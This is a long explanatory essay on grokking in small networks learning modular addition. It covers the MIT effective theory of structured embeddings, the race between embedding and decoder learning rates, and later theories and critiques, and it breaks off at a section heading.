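# Grokking and modular addition: the MIT effective theories, the weight-norm account, and the Clock and Pizza algorithms

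## What grokking is, and what the MIT researchers set out to explain

Grokking is delayed generalization in neural networks. A network learns to answer every example in its training set but keeps failing on other examples, often doing no better than a guess. After much more training, it gets those right as well. Power, Burda and colleagues gave the first full description in *Grokking* (January 2022), from experiments at OpenAI with very small networks and very small arithmetic problems. They had presented a first version, *Grokking* (2021), at a workshop. Robert Heinlein coined the word in his science fiction to mean understanding a thing so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

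OpenAI researchers discovered grokking by accident. Engineers usually stop training once a network has fitted its training set and started to do worse on new examples. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) reports that a member of the team went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. In both accounts, a network that had seemed to fail was later found to solve problems it had not been trained on.

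### Addition on a clock face

The standard problem for studying grokking is modular addition, which is addition with a wrap-around. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The 12 is the modulus, usually written p. Given any two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the network must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

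The whole problem fits in a table with p rows and p columns. For p = 12 the table has 144 cells. Power and colleagues used p = 97 (9,409 cells), and Zhong and colleagues used p = 59 (3,481). The experimenter picks some share of the cells at random as training examples and holds back the rest as a test (many papers say "validation"). A network could get the training cells right by memorizing each sum separately, but that wouldn't help with the held-out cells, where a blind guess at p = 97 is right about one time in a hundred. Accuracy on the held-out cells therefore makes it easy to tell a network that has memorized from one that has found something general.

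The task is harder than it looks to a person, because the network receives the numbers as bare symbols rather than quantities. Nothing about the symbol for 8 indicates that 8 comes after 7, or that 0 and 96 are neighbours when p = 97. The network has to learn any such order from the pattern of answers in the training cells.

### What is inside such a network

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose coefficients, called weights, start as random numbers and change during training. The first step looks up each input symbol's embedding, a list of numbers that training also adjusts. An embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per number in the list. The rest of the network, called the decoder, turns the embeddings of two inputs into an answer. It produces a score, or logit, for every candidate answer, and the candidate with the highest logit is the prediction.

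In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network for addition modulo 67 that is small enough to describe in full. It has 3,216 weights, arranged as a column of 24 numbers for each of the 67 possible inputs and another for each of the 67 possible answers. Given a and b, the network adds their input columns, replaces every negative entry in the sum with zero, and picks the answer whose column most closely matches the result.

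The step that zeroes the negative entries is a ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), and the network needs it, or some other step that does more than add and scale. Without one, every logit would be the sum of a quantity that depends only on a and a quantity that depends only on b. Averaged over the whole table, the correct answer's logit would then equal the logit of the answer one too high, so the correct answer could not have the highest logit in every cell.

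Many of the networks in the grokking papers are small transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer also has a component called attention, which uses the inputs to compute how much of each symbol's vector to pass forward. This amount and the vector it multiplies both depend on the inputs, so attention lets the network multiply its inputs together. Zhong and colleagues base much of their argument for two different addition algorithms on this ability.

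Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. At each step, an optimizer adjusts every weight to reduce the loss on the training examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Researchers also track the test loss, which is the loss on the held-out cells, but the optimizer never uses it. Grokking is strange because the test loss falls thousands of steps after the training loss has come close to zero, when the training examples barely change the weights.

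Weight decay is one force that keeps acting after that point. It is a rule that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, however well the network is doing. Engineers use it, like other kinds of regularization, to discourage a network from fitting its training data with an unnecessarily elaborate solution. The quantity it presses on is the weight norm. Square every weight in the network, add up the squares and take the square root:

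‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If the n weights are the coordinates of a single point, the norm is that point's distance from the origin.

Embeddings may have hundreds of dimensions, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. A plot along the first two of these directions, or principal components, preserves as much of the spread as two dimensions can. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, made such plots for a transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings as it learned addition modulo 53. The plots showed no structure while the network was only fitting its training set, but when it generalized perfectly, the numbers lay on a circle. The OpenAI team had also seen a circle. Liu and colleagues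 acknowledge that a projection can miss structure that exists, so an early plot without structure is weaker evidence than a later one with clear structure.

### The first report

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of operations, including modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. Their main example was division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. The network answered the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. At step 10,000 it still showed little sign of generalizing to the other half, and it took nearly a million steps to do as well there.

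The wait depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For the permutations of five objects, with a training share of about 25 to 30%, Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the data lengthened the time to generalize by 40 to 50%. If that rate compounds over the five points from 30% down to 25%, the wait grows five- to eightfold.

They also checked that the networks could easily memorize, by giving up to 3,000 training examples answers taken from other examples, so that no simple rule could cover them all. Every run still reached 100% accuracy on its training set, including the scrambled answers, at about the same point in training. Scrambling up to about 1,000 answers reduced generalization only modestly. Since a network can store the entire training set, even with scrambled answers, it is not obvious why training would lead it to find the rule.

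They guessed that random noise in the training procedure gradually moves the weights into flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. In a preliminary test on the permutation task, they trained many copies of a network until about half had generalized, and found a strong rank correlation of −0.80 between sharpness (the opposite of flatness) and test accuracy. This result comes from one task and doesn't show whether flatness produces generalization or merely accompanies it. They also suspected that grokking differs from double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls, rises and falls again, because in their experiments the second fall came so long after the network had fitted the training data. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later argued that the two are aspects of one phenomenon, according to MIT Technology Review.

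### Three puzzles, and a method from physics

Liu and colleagues at MIT divided the mystery into three questions:

- Why do these networks generalize at all?
- Why does the time to generalize grow without limit as the training set shrinks towards a critical size?
- Under what conditions does generalization come late?

These questions are separate. Even when a network generalizes promptly, we still need to explain why it generalizes, and a good account of what it has learned may not explain the delay. The group argued that generalization comes from well-structured embeddings, and that the critical training set size is the least data that can determine this structure. They attributed the delay to poorly chosen training settings.

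To do this, they built what physicists call an effective theory. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* follows the particle physicist Howard Georgi in defining this as an appropriate description of the important physics within a limited domain. Thermodynamics is the usual example, since an engineer can design with it without knowing anything about the atoms in the materials. *Emergence* (2025) points out that an effective theory can be useful even if nobody has derived it from a finer-grained theory, or if no finer-grained theory exists. General relativity, for example, is useful in astrophysics even though there is no accepted quantum theory of gravity.

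Liu and colleagues' theory leaves out nearly all the detail of how the optimizer moves each weight in a network. It follows only the positions of the embeddings, which move to lower a simplified "effective loss" that doesn't depend on the decoder. The simplification is justified only if the theory predicts what real networks do. They built it for a narrow case, a toy model that learns ordinary addition without the wrap-around, and later used a transformer trained on modular addition to see whether the same picture held. Researchers are still pursuing a broader theory of learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is starting to emerge, while granting that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning.

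### The MIT papers and the disputes they opened

The effective-theory paper came out in May 2022. Its authors were Ziming Liu, Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and Mike Williams, of MIT's physics department and its Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions. That October, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) shifted the emphasis to the weight norm and explained the delay as the time the norm takes to fall into the range where networks generalize. The paper also reported grokking outside arithmetic, on images, film reviews and molecules, though usually in a milder form.

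Meanwhile, Neel Nanda and colleagues had analyzed a trained network and worked out the trigonometry it used to add. In June 2023, Ziqian Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Jacob Andreas replied that some networks learn this method, which they named the Clock, while others learn one they named the Pizza. Their paper shifted the focus somewhat from when a network generalizes to what it has learned by the time it does.

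Researchers still disagree about whether the weight norm causes the delay. The norm might instead fall alongside some other change that is the actual cause. The showcase run in the first report of grokking used no weight decay, but this is not decisive evidence against the weight-norm account, because *Omnigrok* allows for implicit pressures on the weights besides weight decay, and its own molecule experiments ran without weight decay. Stronger evidence would come from measuring the norm in a network that groks or, better, from an experiment that changes only the norm.

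The dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms is partly about evidence and partly about what makes two algorithms different. Both start with numbers on a circle and give the right sum. "How they leverage these sines and cosines are different," Liu told Quanta Magazine, which he considers enough to make them different algorithms. A sceptic could accept every measurement in the paper and still ask whether they are two versions of one procedure.

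It is unclear how far findings about grokking in modular addition apply to other neural networks. Michaud told Quanta that grokking is a good "model organism" for deep learning, and Pearce and colleagues call modular addition the fruit fly of the field. Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else networks now do. Fruit flies became important in genetics because what biologists learned from them also held in other animals, and the case for studying modular addition similarly depends on evidence that what researchers learn from it holds in other networks.

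## The view that generalization comes from structured embeddings

Liu and colleagues answered their first two questions with a network simple enough to reason about on paper. It looks up the embeddings of two numbers, adds them, and passes the total to the decoder, so its output for a and b is

Dec(E_a + E_b)

Training adjusts the embeddings and the decoder, which is a small multilayer network. The decoder's input is always the sum of the two embeddings, a step that training does not change. The task is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to p − 1. Since E_a + E_b equals E_b + E_a, the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) count as one example, so there are p(p + 1)/2 examples. Most of the tests use p = 10, which gives 55.

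In one version of the task, the decoder selects from a list of answers. In the other, it must output a fixed random vector Y_c that serves as the label for the sum c. Because the vectors are random, the label for 14 is no more likely to be close to the label for 13 than to any other, so the network can learn how the numbers relate only from which pairs share a label.

### Parallelograms

Suppose the training set includes 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. The decoder learns to return the label for 14 when its input is E_6 + E_8. If E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8, the decoder gets the same input for the new pair and returns the correct answer. Liu and colleagues call four embeddings with E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n a parallelogram, because E_i and E_j are opposite corners of one, and E_m and E_n are the other two. If all four points lie on a line, the parallelogram is flat.

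Two short arguments link parallelograms to training. The first shows that zero training loss rules out false parallelograms, in which E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n but i + j ≠ m + n. If two training pairs have the same embedding sum, the decoder receives the same input for both and gives the same output. With zero training loss, that output must be the correct label for both pairs. Different sums have different labels, so i + j = m + n.

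The second argument runs in the opposite direction and explains why parallelograms form. It assumes an "ideal model", which has zero training loss and an injective decoder, meaning one that never sends two different inputs to the same output. If two training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) satisfy i + j = m + n, the decoder gives both the same label. Because the decoder is injective, its inputs must be equal, so E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

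The second argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the decoder is injective. A real decoder can memorize two training pairs with the same sum by mapping two different points to the same label, and then nothing forces the embeddings to move. The argument therefore describes what a network would learn if its decoder couldn't memorize in this way.

Liu and colleagues measure a network's structure with the representation quality index (RQI), the share of parallelograms allowed by correct addition that are present in the learned embeddings, up to a small numerical tolerance. Embeddings evenly spaced along a line, E_k = a + kb for some vectors a and b, contain every allowed parallelogram and have an RQI of 1. Random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0.

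"Towards Understanding Grokking" also predicts accuracy from the embeddings alone. It counts a held-out pair as correct if the pair forms a parallelogram with some training pair. The predicted accuracy is the fraction of all pairs that are either training pairs or held-out pairs counted as correct.

### An example with four numbers

With the numbers 0 to 3 there are ten pairs:

| Sum | Pairs |
|---|---|
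| 0 | (0,0) |
| 1 | (0,1) |
| 2 | (0,2), (1,1) |
| 3 | (0,3), (1,2) |
| 4 | (1,3), (2,2) |
| 5 | (2,3) |
| 6 | (3,3) |

Train an ideal model on five of them: (0,2), (1,1), (0,3), (1,2) and (2,2). The two pairs that sum to 2 give E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, which puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2. The two pairs that sum to 3 give E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2. Solving these for E_2 and E_3:

E_2 = 2E_1 − E_0

E_3 = 3E_1 − 2E_0

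Every step from one number to the next is now the same vector, E_1 − E_0, so the four embeddings are evenly spaced on a line. The pair (1,3) is not in the training set, but E_1 + E_3 and 2E_2 both equal 4E_1 − 2E_0. The decoder has learned to map 2E_2 to 4, because (2,2) is in the training set, so it outputs 4 for (1,3) as well.

Removing (1,2) from the training set leaves the first equation in place but eliminates the second. E_3 then occurs only in the training pair (0,3), and the decoder can assign the label for 3 to E_0 + E_3 wherever E_3 is. E_1 + E_3 would equal 2E_2 only by chance, so the model fails on (1,3), and also on (1,2).

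Even when the embeddings form a perfect line, the network may not answer every pair correctly. The pair (2,3) sums to 5, but no training pair does, so the decoder has never produced that label and cannot infer which random vector represents it. The same is true of (0,0), (0,1) and (3,3). With the five training pairs, the RQI is 1 but the predicted accuracy is only six out of ten. In ordinary addition, the two smallest and two largest sums each come from a single pair, so the network can answer those four pairs only if they are in the training set.

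Liu and colleagues write that a training set which fixes a unique line "would result in perfect generalization", and this needs a qualification. Fixing a line through p numbers takes p − 2 independent equations, and n training pairs that share a sum supply at most n − 1. For p = 10, the ten pairs that sum to 8 or 9 supply the eight equations needed, so 18% of the data can fix the line. But those ten are all the pairs with those sums, so a network trained on them alone would have a flawless line and get every held-out pair wrong. To answer everything, it would need at least one pair for each of the 19 possible sums plus eight more for the equations, which makes 27 pairs, or 49% of the data. (Modular addition is kinder here, since each answer occurs p times in the table.)

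### How fast the embeddings line up

So far the theory says where the embeddings should end up. The time they take comes from the effective loss:

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀

ℓ₀ = Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

Z₀ = Σ |E_k|²

The sum in ℓ₀ runs over possible parallelograms, each defined by two training pairs, (i, j) and (m, n), with the same answer. Each term acts like a spring that pulls E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n together.

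The springs come from a simplified picture of the decoder. Suppose that the decoder is roughly linear, so that Dec(x) ≈ Ax + b, and that two inputs r and r′ share a label y. Gradient descent pushes both inputs in whatever direction brings their outputs closer to y. Subtract one motion from the other, and b and y cancel:

d(r − r′)/dt = −η AᵀA (r − r′)

Here η is the learning rate of the embeddings. The gap between the two inputs shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. With standard random initialization, AᵀA starts close to the identity matrix, and it stays there if the decoder changes very slowly, which gives the terms in ℓ₀. In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) later derived the same attraction for pairs of embeddings that are close enough for the decoder to be approximately linear between them.

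Shrinking every embedding to zero would relax all the springs, but the network could then no longer distinguish the numbers. Dividing by Z₀ removes any benefit from shrinking all the embeddings together, because ℓ₀ and Z₀ both grow with the square of the embeddings' scale and their ratio stays the same.

Two quantities therefore stay constant: Z₀ and the sum of all the embeddings, C = ΣE_k. Z₀ is constant because rescaling the embeddings leaves ℓ_eff unchanged, so the gradient of ℓ_eff has no component in the direction of rescaling. For C, each spring pushes E_i and E_j one way and E_m and E_n equally far the other way, so the pushes cancel in the sum. The division by Z₀ also adds a small push proportional to each embedding, so C is constant only if it starts at zero. It does in this theory, because Liu and colleagues first shift the embeddings so that their average is zero.

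Since ℓ₀ is quadratic, the pull on each embedding is a linear function of all the embeddings' positions. Take one embedding dimension at a time (they all obey the same equations) and write the p positions as a list R. Then

dR/dt = −HR

where H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. A matrix like this has p special patterns of positions, its eigenvectors, each of which shrinks without changing shape. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). The equation omits the term that keeps Z₀ constant, but that term multiplies all the embeddings by one common factor, so it makes no difference to how fast one pattern shrinks relative to another.

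Two of the eigenvalues are always zero, because moving every embedding by the same amount stretches no spring, and neither does spacing the embeddings more widely along their line. These movements change a and b in E_k = a + kb, which training does not alter. If all the other eigenvalues are positive, every departure from the line shrinks to zero. If a third eigenvalue is zero, the embeddings can move in some other way without stretching a spring, as E_3 can in the example without (1,2), so they need not end up on a line.

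The third-smallest eigenvalue, λ₃, sets the decay rate of the slowest-decaying departure, so it serves as a grokking rate. That departure shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in time 1/λ₃, or 1/(λ₃η) training steps of size η.

The four-number example shows how data change the rate. Set Z₀ to 1 and count each parallelogram once. Training on the five pairs gives λ₃ ≈ 5.5. Removing (1,2) gives λ₃ = 0, and the line never forms. Adding (1,3) to the original five gives λ₃ = 12. The extra pair adds no information about where the embeddings should go, because the other equations already imply it, but it adds another spring, so they get there about 2.2 times as fast. (Liu and colleagues average over the parallelograms instead of summing, which makes the speed-up about 1.4.) According to the theory, the wait grows as the training set shrinks because there are fewer springs, so λ₃ tends to fall, and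 below some size it usually reaches zero.

### How well the predictions held up

In their first test, Liu and colleagues trained networks with one-dimensional embeddings on different shares of the 55 pairs for p = 10. The accuracy they predicted from the embeddings agreed well with the accuracy they measured. In this setting, parallelograms account for most of the network's correct answers on new pairs.

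To predict the critical training fraction, they calculated the probability that a random training set fixes a unique line. This probability rises sharply at a training fraction of around 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs. They then trained real networks and counted the steps to an RQI above 0.95. The number of steps changed abruptly at the same fraction. Above it, networks found the line, and they found it sooner with more data. I think this is the theory's best result, because the prediction uses only linear algebra on the list of training pairs. However, it predicts only when the line forms, and by the count above, 22 pairs are too few to answer every held-out sum.

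The match was looser for the paths the embeddings take. Liu and colleagues plotted the positions of the ten numbers over time, both in the theory and in a trained network. The two plots agree qualitatively, and in both the numbers reach the line after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, when the slowest departure from it should have shrunk to about 5% of its original size. Liu and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences arise because the theory has no decoder.

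The theory gives an upper limit on the number of parallelograms that a training set can produce, but Liu and colleagues found that trained networks usually formed far fewer, even with settings chosen to help. They repeated the four-number case with six training pairs, which are enough to force a line in the ideal model. Depending on the settings and the random start, networks formed either the line or a looser arrangement, and every looser arrangement that the equations permit appeared. Networks whose decoders learned more slowly formed more parallelograms, so the decoder strongly affects whether a network forms the structure that its training set allows.

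Liu and colleagues extended the idea to the six ways of rearranging three objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. They used a matrix for each embedding and multiplied the matrices instead of adding vectors. Deducing a new parallelogram takes three known ones, compared with two for addition, and the threshold was around half the data. Here the accuracy predicted from parallelograms was only a lower bound on the measured accuracy, so they concluded that some other mechanism must also contribute to generalization.

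### What the theory presupposes

Zero training loss is the weakest of the assumptions, since any network that groks comes close to it. The assumption that the decoder is injective is much stronger, and it cannot fully hold for modular addition.

On a clock face, (k + 1) + j and k + (j + 1) are the same sum, so exact parallelograms would make the step from E_k to E_{k+1} the same for every k, including the step from 11 back to 0. Twelve equal steps that return to their starting point must each be zero, which would put all twelve numbers at the same point. A network that adds its embeddings and still gets modular addition right must therefore have a decoder that maps different points to the same answer.

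This is what Liu and colleagues saw when they gave the toy model modular addition. The numbers formed a circle, and the decoder divided the plane into regions like pizza slices, with one answer per slice. On a circle, pairs with the same answer have sums at different distances from the centre, so they are not parallelograms by ordinary (Euclidean) distance, and a perfect circle would score badly on RQI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring distance in a way that treats points within a slice as close together. That seems a reasonable repair, but the distance would then depend on the decoder, and the theory owes its simplicity to leaving the decoder out. (The slices later became the basis of the Pizza algorithm.)

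Extra dimensions cause a similar problem. Embeddings may form a perfect line in one dimension but be random in all the others. The RQI would be close to 0, yet the network could generalize well if its decoder ignored the random dimensions.

The theory also assumes that the network adds its embeddings. The critical fraction therefore depends on the network as well as the data, because it is the amount of data needed when part of the solution is already built into the network. Baek and colleagues studied this dependence with relations among 30 elements, such as "x is less than y" or "x and y leave the same remainder when divided by 3". They asked how many yes-or-no answers it takes to single out one relation from all those of its kind. Of the 900 possible questions, the remainder relation takes about 48 and an ordering takes about 108.

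Their networks' accuracy rose at roughly these scales, but somewhat later than predicted, because some training examples repeat what others imply and because a network also needs data to learn what kind of relation it is modeling. The networks needed the least extra data for this when the decoder's design suited the task, for instance when it received the difference between two embeddings and had to learn an ordering. A transformer that has to learn how to combine its inputs should likewise need more data than the toy model.

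### Evidence from changing the embeddings

Outside the toy model, Liu and colleagues' main evidence was the circle in their transformer's embeddings. The circle might only be a by-product of generalization, so they also replaced the 256-dimensional embeddings with their projections onto the first few principal components from the end of training. Those few directions were enough for 99% accuracy.

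*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) provides a more direct test by training a network on addition modulo 113 with four kinds of embeddings and comparing the delay before it generalizes. The network grokked in the usual way with one-hot embeddings, which contain no information about the numbers, and with embeddings from a GPT language model, which contain general information about integers. With Fourier embeddings, built from the sines and cosines that trained networks tend to learn, it generalized perfectly as soon as it had memorized the training set. With binary embeddings, which carry the order of the numbers, it also improved steadily without the long delay.

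This is good evidence that embeddings with the right structure are enough to remove the delay, but it doesn't show that the structure has to form in the embeddings. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes transformers with random, frozen embeddings that still grokked elementary modular arithmetic. A similar wave-like structure appeared at the output end of the network instead. This fits the general view that generalization comes from structured representations, since structure did form in a later layer. But RQI and the effective loss refer only to the input embeddings, which stayed fixed in this experiment.

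Some of the structure may even be there before training. In *Some thoughts on Grokking*, Kitouni projected the untrained embeddings onto the two directions that matter most at the end of training and found the circle already largely visible. He suggests that the network picks out a good representation at the start and then removes the noise, but I am cautious about this.

When there are more dimensions than points, some projection will always place random points on a perfect circle, so finding a circle in hindsight is less surprising than it sounds. Kitouni also notes that a network can generalize without a neat circle in its first two components, because the structure may be spread over several components at different frequencies.

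*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) accepts the link between geometry and generalization but objects that it does not explain why the geometry arises. The paper reports orderly embeddings after generalization in modular arithmetic, number comparison and graph completion, and proposes that the symmetry of the task produces them. Liu and colleagues can explain the geometry for ordinary addition in the toy model, where the springs come from pairs that share a label, but they have no equivalent derivation for the transformer's circle.

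*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) raises the possibility of grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones and learns no embeddings of this kind. If the same delay occurs there, a theory about embeddings could explain at most one variety of grokking.

Even in the toy model, 1/(λ₃η) is the time the embeddings take to line up, not the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. If the decoder can fit the training pairs only once the embeddings have lined up, fitting and generalization happen together and there is no grokking. A delay occurs only if the decoder memorizes the training pairs before then. The effective theory doesn't include the decoder, so it can't predict this.

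## Four outcomes of training, and the race between embeddings and decoder

Whether generalization comes late depends on how soon the decoder memorizes the training set, and Liu and colleagues studied this by experiment. They trained networks under many combinations of settings and sorted the runs by when each network passed 90% accuracy on its training examples and on the held-out ones:

| Outcome | Passes 90% in training within 100,000 steps | Passes 90% on held-out examples within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
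|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

They call the settings that lead to comprehension or grokking the "Goldilocks zone", since the network generalizes in both cases.

### How a fast decoder gets in the way

Training updates both the embeddings and the decoder to lower the same loss. A decoder that learns quickly can fit the training pairs while the embeddings are still scattered at random, and the loss is then too close to zero to move the embeddings much. If the decoder learns more slowly, the loss stays high for longer and keeps pulling together the embedding sums that share a label. Liu and colleagues compare the embeddings to particles whose attraction to one another builds structure, while the decoder exerts an outside force that can disrupt it.

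To map this race, they gave the toy model's embeddings and decoder separate learning rates and varied each from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². The task was ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, with 45 pairs for training and 10 held back. A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorized the training pairs. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalized, but only after a long time, because the decoder trained so slowly. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

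Liu and colleagues then fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 10⁻³ and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. All four outcomes appeared in both versions of the addition task and in the task on permutations of three objects. When the decoder learned fast, little weight decay led to memorization, and heavy weight decay led to confusion because the decoder was too constrained to fit even the training set. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorization. They interpreted this as evidence that grokking is an undesirable result of "improperly tuned hyperparameters" and that better settings can eliminate it.

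With a slow decoder, training on small batches of examples led to grokking and large batches led to comprehension, which they attributed to the noise that small batches add. Starting the embeddings closer together also helped. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

The addition diagrams are based on only ten held-out pairs, so a model must get all ten right to exceed 90% accuracy, and one wrong answer can change a run's classification from comprehension to memorization. If the ten include 0 + 0, whose sum no other pair shares, the model cannot pass the test under any settings.

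### The transformer on addition modulo 53

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in the transformer whose embeddings form a circle when it generalizes. It grokked when they trained the embeddings and the decoder with the same settings. To track the embeddings' structure without relying on a two-dimensional plot, they computed an effective dimension. Principal component analysis gives the share σ_i of the embeddings' variance that lies along each direction i, and the effective dimension is

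D = e^S, where S = −Σ σ_i log σ_i

If the variance is spread equally over n directions, the effective dimension D equals n, so a perfect circle has an effective dimension of 2. Across 100 random seeds, the effective dimension rose until the network generalized and then fell sharply. Liu and colleagues suggest that the decoder comes to rely on a low-dimensional structure and prunes the other directions. Because the fall comes after generalization, it is better evidence of this pruning than of what made the network generalize.

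Restraining the decoder shortened the delay before generalization. With a high rate of dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, the network generalized in under 1,000 steps and the grokking disappeared.

A moderate amount of weight decay on the decoder made the transformer generalize much sooner, but had no such benefit in the toy model. Liu and colleagues guess that the difference comes from the size of the embeddings, which have 256 dimensions in the transformer and one in the toy model. With so much spare capacity, the decoder may need weight decay to keep it simple. They did not test this guess.

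### Putting the decoder into the theory

Baek and colleagues tried to derive the outcome of the race in 2024, using their relations among 30 elements. Take two elements that belong together, such as two numbers with the same remainder when divided by 3. Let r be half the gap between their embeddings and suppose the decoder is roughly linear over that gap, with matrix A. Training then changes both:

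dA/dt = −2η_A A r rᵀ

dr/dt = −η_x AᵀA r

Here η_A is the decoder's learning rate and η_x is the embeddings'. The equation for r describes the same spring as in the effective loss, and the equation for A describes how that spring weakens as the decoder becomes less sensitive to the difference between the two points. If the gap closes before the spring loses its force, the embeddings merge, which Baek and colleagues identify with generalization. Otherwise the embeddings stay apart and the decoder has only memorized that the two points share a label.

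Write a for the strength of the decoder's response along the gap and c for the size of the gap. The quantity

C = a²/(2η_A) − c²/η_x

stays constant during training, so the starting values and the learning rates settle the outcome in advance. The embeddings merge if C is positive and stay apart if it is negative. For random starting values with typical sizes σ_a and σ_c, the probability of merging is

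P = (2/π) arctan[(σ_a/σ_c) √(η_x/(2η_A))]

If σ_a and σ_c are equal, the formula gives 39% when the two learning rates are the same, 73% when the embeddings learn ten times as fast as the decoder, and 14% when the decoder learns ten times as fast as the embeddings.

The formula depends on the ratio of the learning rates, so the boundary between generalization and memorization should have a slope of +1 on a log-log plot. Baek and colleagues instead report a slope of −1 in their experiments, with generalization when the product of the two rates is below about 10⁻⁷. They present this as a confirmation of the theory, but raising the embedding learning rate makes generalization more likely under the ratio rule and less likely under the product rule. They do not reconcile the two rules. Both rules do imply that speeding up the decoder favours memorization, which Liu and colleagues also saw.

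Baek and colleagues also found that changing the decoder's weight decay did not move the boundary. They count this as support for the theory, but their equations leave out weight decay, so the theory doesn't explain why changing it had no effect.

Their experiments on the decoder's depth fit the race explanation better. Held-out accuracy was highest at an intermediate depth for all four relations they tried. A decoder that is too simple cannot use even a good arrangement of embeddings, and one that is too complex can fit a random arrangement, so in both cases training does not push the embeddings toward a useful arrangement.

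### Which boundaries follow from theory

The effective loss leaves out the decoder, so it cannot predict a boundary that depends on the decoder's learning rate or weight decay. Liu and colleagues' phase diagrams are therefore observations, and the idea of a race explains them only qualitatively. Baek and colleagues did derive a boundary between generalization and memorization, but it has the wrong slope. Neither theory gives the boundary between comprehension and grokking.

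The boundaries between outcomes also depend on the step limits. The showcase run in the first report of grokking took nearly a million steps to generalize, so under a limit of 100,000 it would very likely have counted as memorization. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that, at a low weight decay, networks took about 98,000 steps to grok when learning two tasks together and about 152,000 when learning three. Under the 2022 criteria, the two-task networks would narrowly count as grokking and the three-task networks as memorization. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes runs at high learning rates that generalized in under 1,000 steps, which would count as comprehension.

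A later theory shows how the edge of memorization moves with the limit. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, studied networks trained with squared-error loss and weight decay, and derived a time to generalize that is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If training stops after T steps, the lowest learning rate that generalizes in time is then roughly

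η* ∝ 1/(λT)

when weight decay is weak. Doubling the number of steps halves this learning rate, so some runs that counted as memorization would now count as grokking.

To test this, they trained a small network on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps at each point of an 84 × 90 grid of settings. The edge had the predicted shape, and a coarser grid of transformers gave a similar result. They fitted the curve's constants to the same edge, so the test supports the curve's shape but provides little evidence about where it should lie.

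In their theory, there is also a weight decay above which the features needed for generalization never become strong enough, however long training lasts. The networks labeled "memorization" in a phase diagram can therefore include both networks that would never generalize and networks that the experimenter stopped too early.

### Bad settings or too little data

There is good evidence that settings can control the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again, which makes each update larger relative to the weights, could induce grokking at any point in training. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj and AlQuabeh (2025) found that adding an embedding layer to simple networks introduced the delay, and that giving the embeddings their own learning rate sped up training.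 But grokking does not require a separate embedding layer, since Pracher and colleagues' small network grokked without one.

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) attribute grokking mainly to the data. They trained a transformer on half the addition table modulo 97, a setup that normally produces grokking, but always kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. In ten runs with different splits, held-out accuracy stayed low. Under an ordinary random split, about half of the held-out cells have their mirror image in the training set, and the new split removed that help. The number of training examples and all the training settings were unchanged.

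Tian and colleagues also scanned learning rates and weight decays for exponentiation modulo 1997, using larger and larger tables. As the tables grew, memorization disappeared and comprehension became more common. They conclude that grokking is a sign of too little training data for the size of the network, and that tuning is secondary. The scans are weaker evidence for this than the split experiment, because none of the scanned runs grokked and the conclusion about grokking is therefore an extrapolation.

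Liu and colleagues removed the delay by tuning, with the training set fixed at 45 of 55 pairs, which is usually enough to determine the line. Their experiments don't show that tuning would help when the training set doesn't determine the rule, and their critical training fraction implies that it often wouldn't.

### How much depends on chance

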